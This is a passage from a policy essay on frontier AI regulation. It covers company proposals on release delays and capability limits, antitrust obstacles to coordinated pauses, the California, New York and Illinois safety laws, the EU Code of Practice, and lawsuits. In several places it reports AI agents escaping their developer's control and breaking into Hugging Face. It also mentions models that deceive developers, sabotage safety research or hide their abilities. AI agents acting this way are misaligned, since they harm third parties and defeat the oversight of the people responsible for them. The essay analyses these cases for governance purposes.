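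After the leak, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state law. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have been asking legislators for less than it recommended in public. The second essay doesn't include bill text for the speed limit, so outsiders can't yet compare the two proposals clause by clause.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want to limit how far AI systems can exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They say the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence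 Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the tester records the probability the model gave that word based on the words before it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor scores lower, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

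Perplexity is cheap to measure and gives a single number, but it is hard to use as a common limit because the score depends on which text the tester chooses and how the software divides it into units. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much better at solving problems. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations as well.

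OpenAI has begun publishing its perplexity figures, which are commercially sensitive. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

OpenAI's complaint that it can't see its rivals' standards is reasonable, but the restrictions on its own evaluators leave those rivals with much the same problem.

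### What the companies released meanwhile

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after announcing its evaluators. A company can sell what it has already built while it delays the next model, so these launches are consistent with a promise to slow the training of later models. But with new models still coming out, customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

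Google's conduct is harder to judge. Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September, the same month that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. Google then launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases don't prove that Google ignored the call, because it may have delayed other work without announcing it, but they give its rivals very little reason to believe that it was waiting.

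### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

An agreement among all the leading companies would deal with this uncertainty, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat a deal between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it was reasonable. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their new models for three months, customers would go without products they might have bought, and each company would face less pressure to improve. Anyone who lost money as a result could sue for three times the loss.

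Good intentions may not protect developers who promise to delay AI models because racing is dangerous. Their reasoning sounds similar to an argument the US Supreme Court rejected in 1978. Members of a society of engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't legally defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

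Companies have more freedom to agree on test methods or share accident information, because common standards can help customers compare products. Jointly deciding when to release a product, or how capable it may be, carries much more legal risk. OpenAI's proposal carries this risk if companies agree on the limits privately. A unilateral delay like Anthropic's is generally safe, since a company can decide alone to sell less. A public offer to wait if the others wait is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. The law can therefore discourage the conditional promises that would be most useful in an assurance game.

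Competitors may still jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition, and this is one advantage of addressing a statement to Washington. If Congress required every developer to wait, none would need a private agreement. Congress could also exempt a supervised agreement from competition law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out certain agreements that the government has approved for national defence, though it isn't obvious that a pause in AI development would qualify. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

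### Self-interest, standards and China

Tech Trenches suspects that the appeals for restraint are partly marketing. It lists warnings that Anthropic published close to a product launch or a step towards selling shares, including the second essay, which appeared 11 days after the company's stock market debut. It concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic also launches products so often that it will rarely publish anything far from a launch.

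Regulation could also protect the leading companies. One that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, evaluators and a 90-day wait much more easily than a smaller competitor. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also objects that Amodei has thought hard about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The secret review of GPT-5.6 gives that worry some basis in fact. These objections support fair and public procedures, but they don't show that waiting is a mistake. Heuer's account of promises allows that a selfish company can still keep a useful promise.

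Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate", so a race to match it would still leave everyone in danger. Anthropic's success also encourages its rivals to build more powerful models. OpenAI copied the practice of using evaluators within two months but gave them much less access, which shows both the strength and the weakness of Amodei's idea.

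Other critics doubt that companies need to slow down at all. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's products often got worse for its author over much of the same period. If so, research may be speeding up less than the test scores suggest, at least for ordinary work. That is a fair warning about the figures, but the models METR found most useful inside Anthropic weren't the ones Anthropic's customers had.

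The objection about China is that American companies would lose their lead if they slowed down and Chinese ones didn't. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He also wants stricter export controls on AI chips, which would slow Chinese developers while American ones took more time over safety. If the American lead is at least six months, a single six-week delay won't remove it, but repeated delays could, especially if Chinese companies can copy what the Americans have already released. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help them manage an accident but doesn't commit either country to slow down.

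## Laws that hold developers to their own published rules

Amodei wants an agency with the power to block a dangerous model, but American states have so far tried something milder. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law under which a large developer writes its own safety framework and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. A court can now decide whether a developer has followed its own rules.

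### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

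The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the review that comes before a release. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what the company must do once a model crosses one. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". A company could probably comply with a framework that has its chief executive look at the test results and decide whether to release the model.

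The company can also change its framework at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

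Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the earlier game with two developers, a fine had to exceed the gain from shipping early to deter it, even when detection was certain. A $1 million fine won't exceed that gain for a flagship model, although a court might count one bad release as several violations, and being sued by the state harms a developer in other ways.

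SB 53 probably does more to improve detection of violations. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company can't punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

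California's main law on frontier AI has a large gap in its coverage of accidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the law didn't require OpenAI to tell the state. A state emergency official said at a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

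### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of the law taking effect, a public dispute began over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which had checked the Seoul pledges, said OpenAI appeared to have skipped safeguards that its framework requires for such a model. These safeguards guard against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

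OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Nolan reports that the company called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also said the model lacked this autonomy, though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped public benchmarks for autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

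The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the accusation remains unproven. Under SB 53, a judge could decide what OpenAI's sentence meant; without the law, OpenAI would have decided that itself. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might not protect the company, because it covers only what a developer says about its compliance. Failing to comply is a separate violation with no such exception.

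OpenAI could avoid the same argument next time by rewriting the sentence. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to follow a plan that it chose itself and can change as needed, and to be honest about it.

### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's law, including the ten subjects a framework must cover. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical. However, in New York developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which might make a very thin framework harder to defend.

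New York's main addition is a permanent, developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. A regulator that follows the same few companies for years should become better at noticing a weak justification than a prosecutor who starts investigating after an accident. But the act doesn't clearly let the office set safety thresholds.

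A large developer also can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. An earlier version of the act required a yearly independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final text doesn't.

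Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to follow a framework and the yearly audit both start on 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and other material it reasonably needs.

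The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. This is stronger than the White House Accord, which doesn't require companies to publish their audits. But the company may also redact the copies it gives state officials, so the officials who decide whether to sue may know less than the auditor.

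An Illinois auditor checks a company against the company's own framework, so the auditor can't fail a company for setting a low standard and meeting it. Responsible Care's auditors made much the same kind of check in the chemical industry, with no measurable effect on emissions. The Illinois version has the advantages of a published report and a state that can impose fines.

### Europe's voluntary code and compulsory duties

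The European Union combines a voluntary code with binding law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this by other adequate means.

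OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the Code's first signatories in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, but the chapter it signed is the one relevant to release decisions. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal matters less than it would under a purely voluntary pledge, because the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

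As in the American states, a signatory writes its own framework and sets its own risk levels, but the Code requires more of that framework. The framework must cover four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. It must also give the European Commission's AI Office its framework, any updates and a report on each model.

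The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can fine a company that refuses. The table compares its powers with those in the three state acts.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2028 | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
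| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside checks | Company describes its own approach | Company describes its own approach | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
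| Power to restrict a model for safety reasons | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act | Yes |

For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, 600 times the Californian maximum. A fine of that size could outweigh the gain from an early launch. But even in Europe, a developer doesn't need approval before it releases a model.

### Suing over false promises

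Governments can also use laws that aren't specific to AI to punish a developer for breaking a promise. Federal and state laws against deceptive business practices forbid companies from misleading the public about things that matter to customers, which can include safety promises.

California used this route on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. He is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California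 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and points to the reports and safeguards it has published since July.

No court has ruled on these claims. But an incident too small to trigger SB 53's reporting rule has led to a lawsuit that could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines. Under the older law, a court could also order limits on how the company tests its next model.

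This route is weaker against safety frameworks that leave room for revision. A company that says "we will never release a model without this safeguard" and then releases one without it is legally exposed, especially if it never meant to keep its word, but a company that says "this is our current policy, and we may revise it" has promised much less. Karnofsky defended Anthropic's rewrite in those terms, and a company's lawyers could use the same argument in court. The legal risk is greater if staff keep describing the policy to customers as a firm commitment after the company has weakened it.

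### Suing over careless releases

A victim can sue for negligence if a company failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it could help people who never used the model. Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that a reasonable developer would have had better safeguards, and that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. The law is unsettled on whether AI developers owe such a duty.

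A voluntary standard can help a court decide what was reasonable. If all the developer's main rivals monitor their models for this kind of attack, its failure to do so is evidence of carelessness. Following common practice is evidence in the developer's favour, but the court can still find it careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs didn't carry radios then, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

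A competitor clause therefore gives a developer weak protection against negligence claims. A developer may stay within its own framework when it weakens its safeguards because a careless rival has released a similar model, but a jury could still find both companies careless.

A company's own framework can also be evidence in a negligence suit. American courts often let juries consider that a company broke its internal rules, but they usually don't treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because a company shouldn't end up worse off for having aimed higher than the law required. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts don't limit existing legal remedies, so negligence claims remain available. But nobody can bring one until someone has been hurt, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the company before it paid the victims.

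### Certification in exchange for protection

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that the government license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Taking part would be voluntary. To give developers a reason to join, the plan would prevent victims from suing participating developers when customers misused their models.

Legislators struggle to write technical rules that stay up to date, and juries aren't well placed to judge a jailbreak test. Under the proposal, a private certifier could hire specialists and revise its standard every few months. Developers would join because protection from lawsuits is worth a lot of money to them, so the arrangement would depend less on their goodwill than a pledge does.

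The main objection is that certifiers would compete for the developers' business. If one certifier requires a three-month test and another requires a three-week test, a company in a hurry will choose the second. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold risky mortgage securities paid for the ratings. Ball answers that the government would review the certifiers and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. That would help, but officials may not discover a lenient certifier until after an accident, and the hospital in the earlier example would have lost its right to sue in the meantime.

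A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 offered developers a much better bargain. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report wouldn't be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. That would rule out ordinary negligence claims. Ball's developers would at least have to satisfy a certifier, whereas this bill's synopsis mainly asks them to publish documents. (SB 315, the act that Pritzker signed in July, contains no such protection.)

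### A framework weakened a week before launch

Suppose a developer's framework forbids general release unless a model's safeguards block 99% of jailbreak attempts in an outside test. A new model's safeguards block 96%. A week before the planned launch, the developer lowers the requirement to 95% and launches on time.

In California, the company has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so the public might not see them until 23 days after the launch. The launch would have violated the old framework, and the Attorney General could have sought a fine, but it probably complies with the amended one. The Attorney General could argue that the old version still applied until the company published the new one, but the company can avoid this argument by publishing the new version on the day it makes the change.

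The company's stated reasons are easier to challenge. If it claims new research justifies the lower figure, but internal messages show it lowered the figure to meet the launch date, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. An employee on the safety team could take those messages to the Attorney General. But if the company openly says it lowered the figure because a rival was about to launch, it has given an honest justification and probably broken no rule.

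New York's office could do no more than this under the act's current text, though it might write a rule requiring companies to send it their amendments promptly. Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois could read the internal test results and see how close to the launch the company made the amendment. The auditor's report might embarrass the company, but it could arrive many months after customers started using the model.

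In Europe, a company that had signed the Code would have to send the AI Office its revised framework and a report on the model. The Commission could then ask why 95% was acceptable when 99% had been necessary a week earlier. If it wasn't satisfied, it could evaluate the model and ask the company to restrict or withdraw it. This is the only one of these regimes that lets an official object that the new rule is too weak, rather than that the company broke it or lied about it.

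Customers or a state could sue for deception if the company kept advertising the 99% standard. If someone later used a jailbreak to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could show the jury that the company itself had thought 99% was necessary. Neither lawsuit would likely stop the launch, since both would probably be filed after it.

If the state laws required a notice period before a company could amend its published rules, the company could no longer weaken them for a model it was about to sell.

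### Promising less

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to make fewer. Suppose one developer makes 40 specific commitments and another makes 10, and each commitment has a 5% chance of an accidental breach in any year. The first developer can expect two breaches a year, four times as many as the second, even though it looks more careful on paper.

At California's maximum fine of $1 million, the extra promises would cost the first developer at most $1.5 million a year on average. That is trivial for a leading company, so the fines alone are a weak reason to promise less. Bad publicity and the use of broken promises in other lawsuits are probably stronger reasons. But small fines are also a weak reason to keep a promise. If the state raised the fines a hundredfold, companies would take their frameworks more seriously but would also word them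 more cautiously.

The evidence that this is already happening is suggestive at best. xAI changed "would" to "may" in its framework in August 2025, but SB 53 wasn't yet law, and the company may have wanted more freedom. OpenAI adopted several new safety practices in 2026 but had not added them to its published framework by the end of November. Either fear of liability or a slow rewrite of the framework would explain the omission.

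Companies also have reasons to promise more. Strong commitments attract staff and customers, and a published framework lets outsiders compare companies. But a company gets these benefits when it makes the promise, before it has to keep it. It may therefore prefer impressive language that a court can't enforce, such as a pledge to reduce risks "appropriately".

The best way to stop a company from avoiding a duty by leaving it out of its framework is for the law to set minimum content. The European Code does this in part. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in 2025, but it signed the Code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation. SB 53 does much less, because it requires a company to discuss ten subjects but sets no particular standard for them.

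Audits make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but a company that has promised very little will still pass. Illinois auditors can usefully recommend improvements to how a company ensures that it complies, but the company can ignore their recommendations. Audits work best combined with minimum content requirements, so that the law sets what the framework must achieve and the auditor checks whether the company achieves it.

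If a law sets minimum content for developers' rules, legislators may choose the wrong minimum or leave it in place too long. The requirement could also protect the largest companies. In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, a year after lobbying against the law. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. This suspicion about OpenAI's motives is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to the policy, because the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

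### Where federal law stands

By the end of November 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law requiring developers to follow their frameworks, and Amodei was still asking for one. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). In September, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

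A 2025 executive order from the Trump administration directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could conflict with that effort. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

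If a federal law set only a minimum standard, as Amodei proposes, Illinois could keep its audits and New York its office. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a weaker national standard, developers might no longer be legally required to follow even the rules they wrote themselves. Under a federal minimum, Illinois would let a developer comply with an approved federal rule instead of the state's act, but only if that rule required independent audits at least as strict as the state's.
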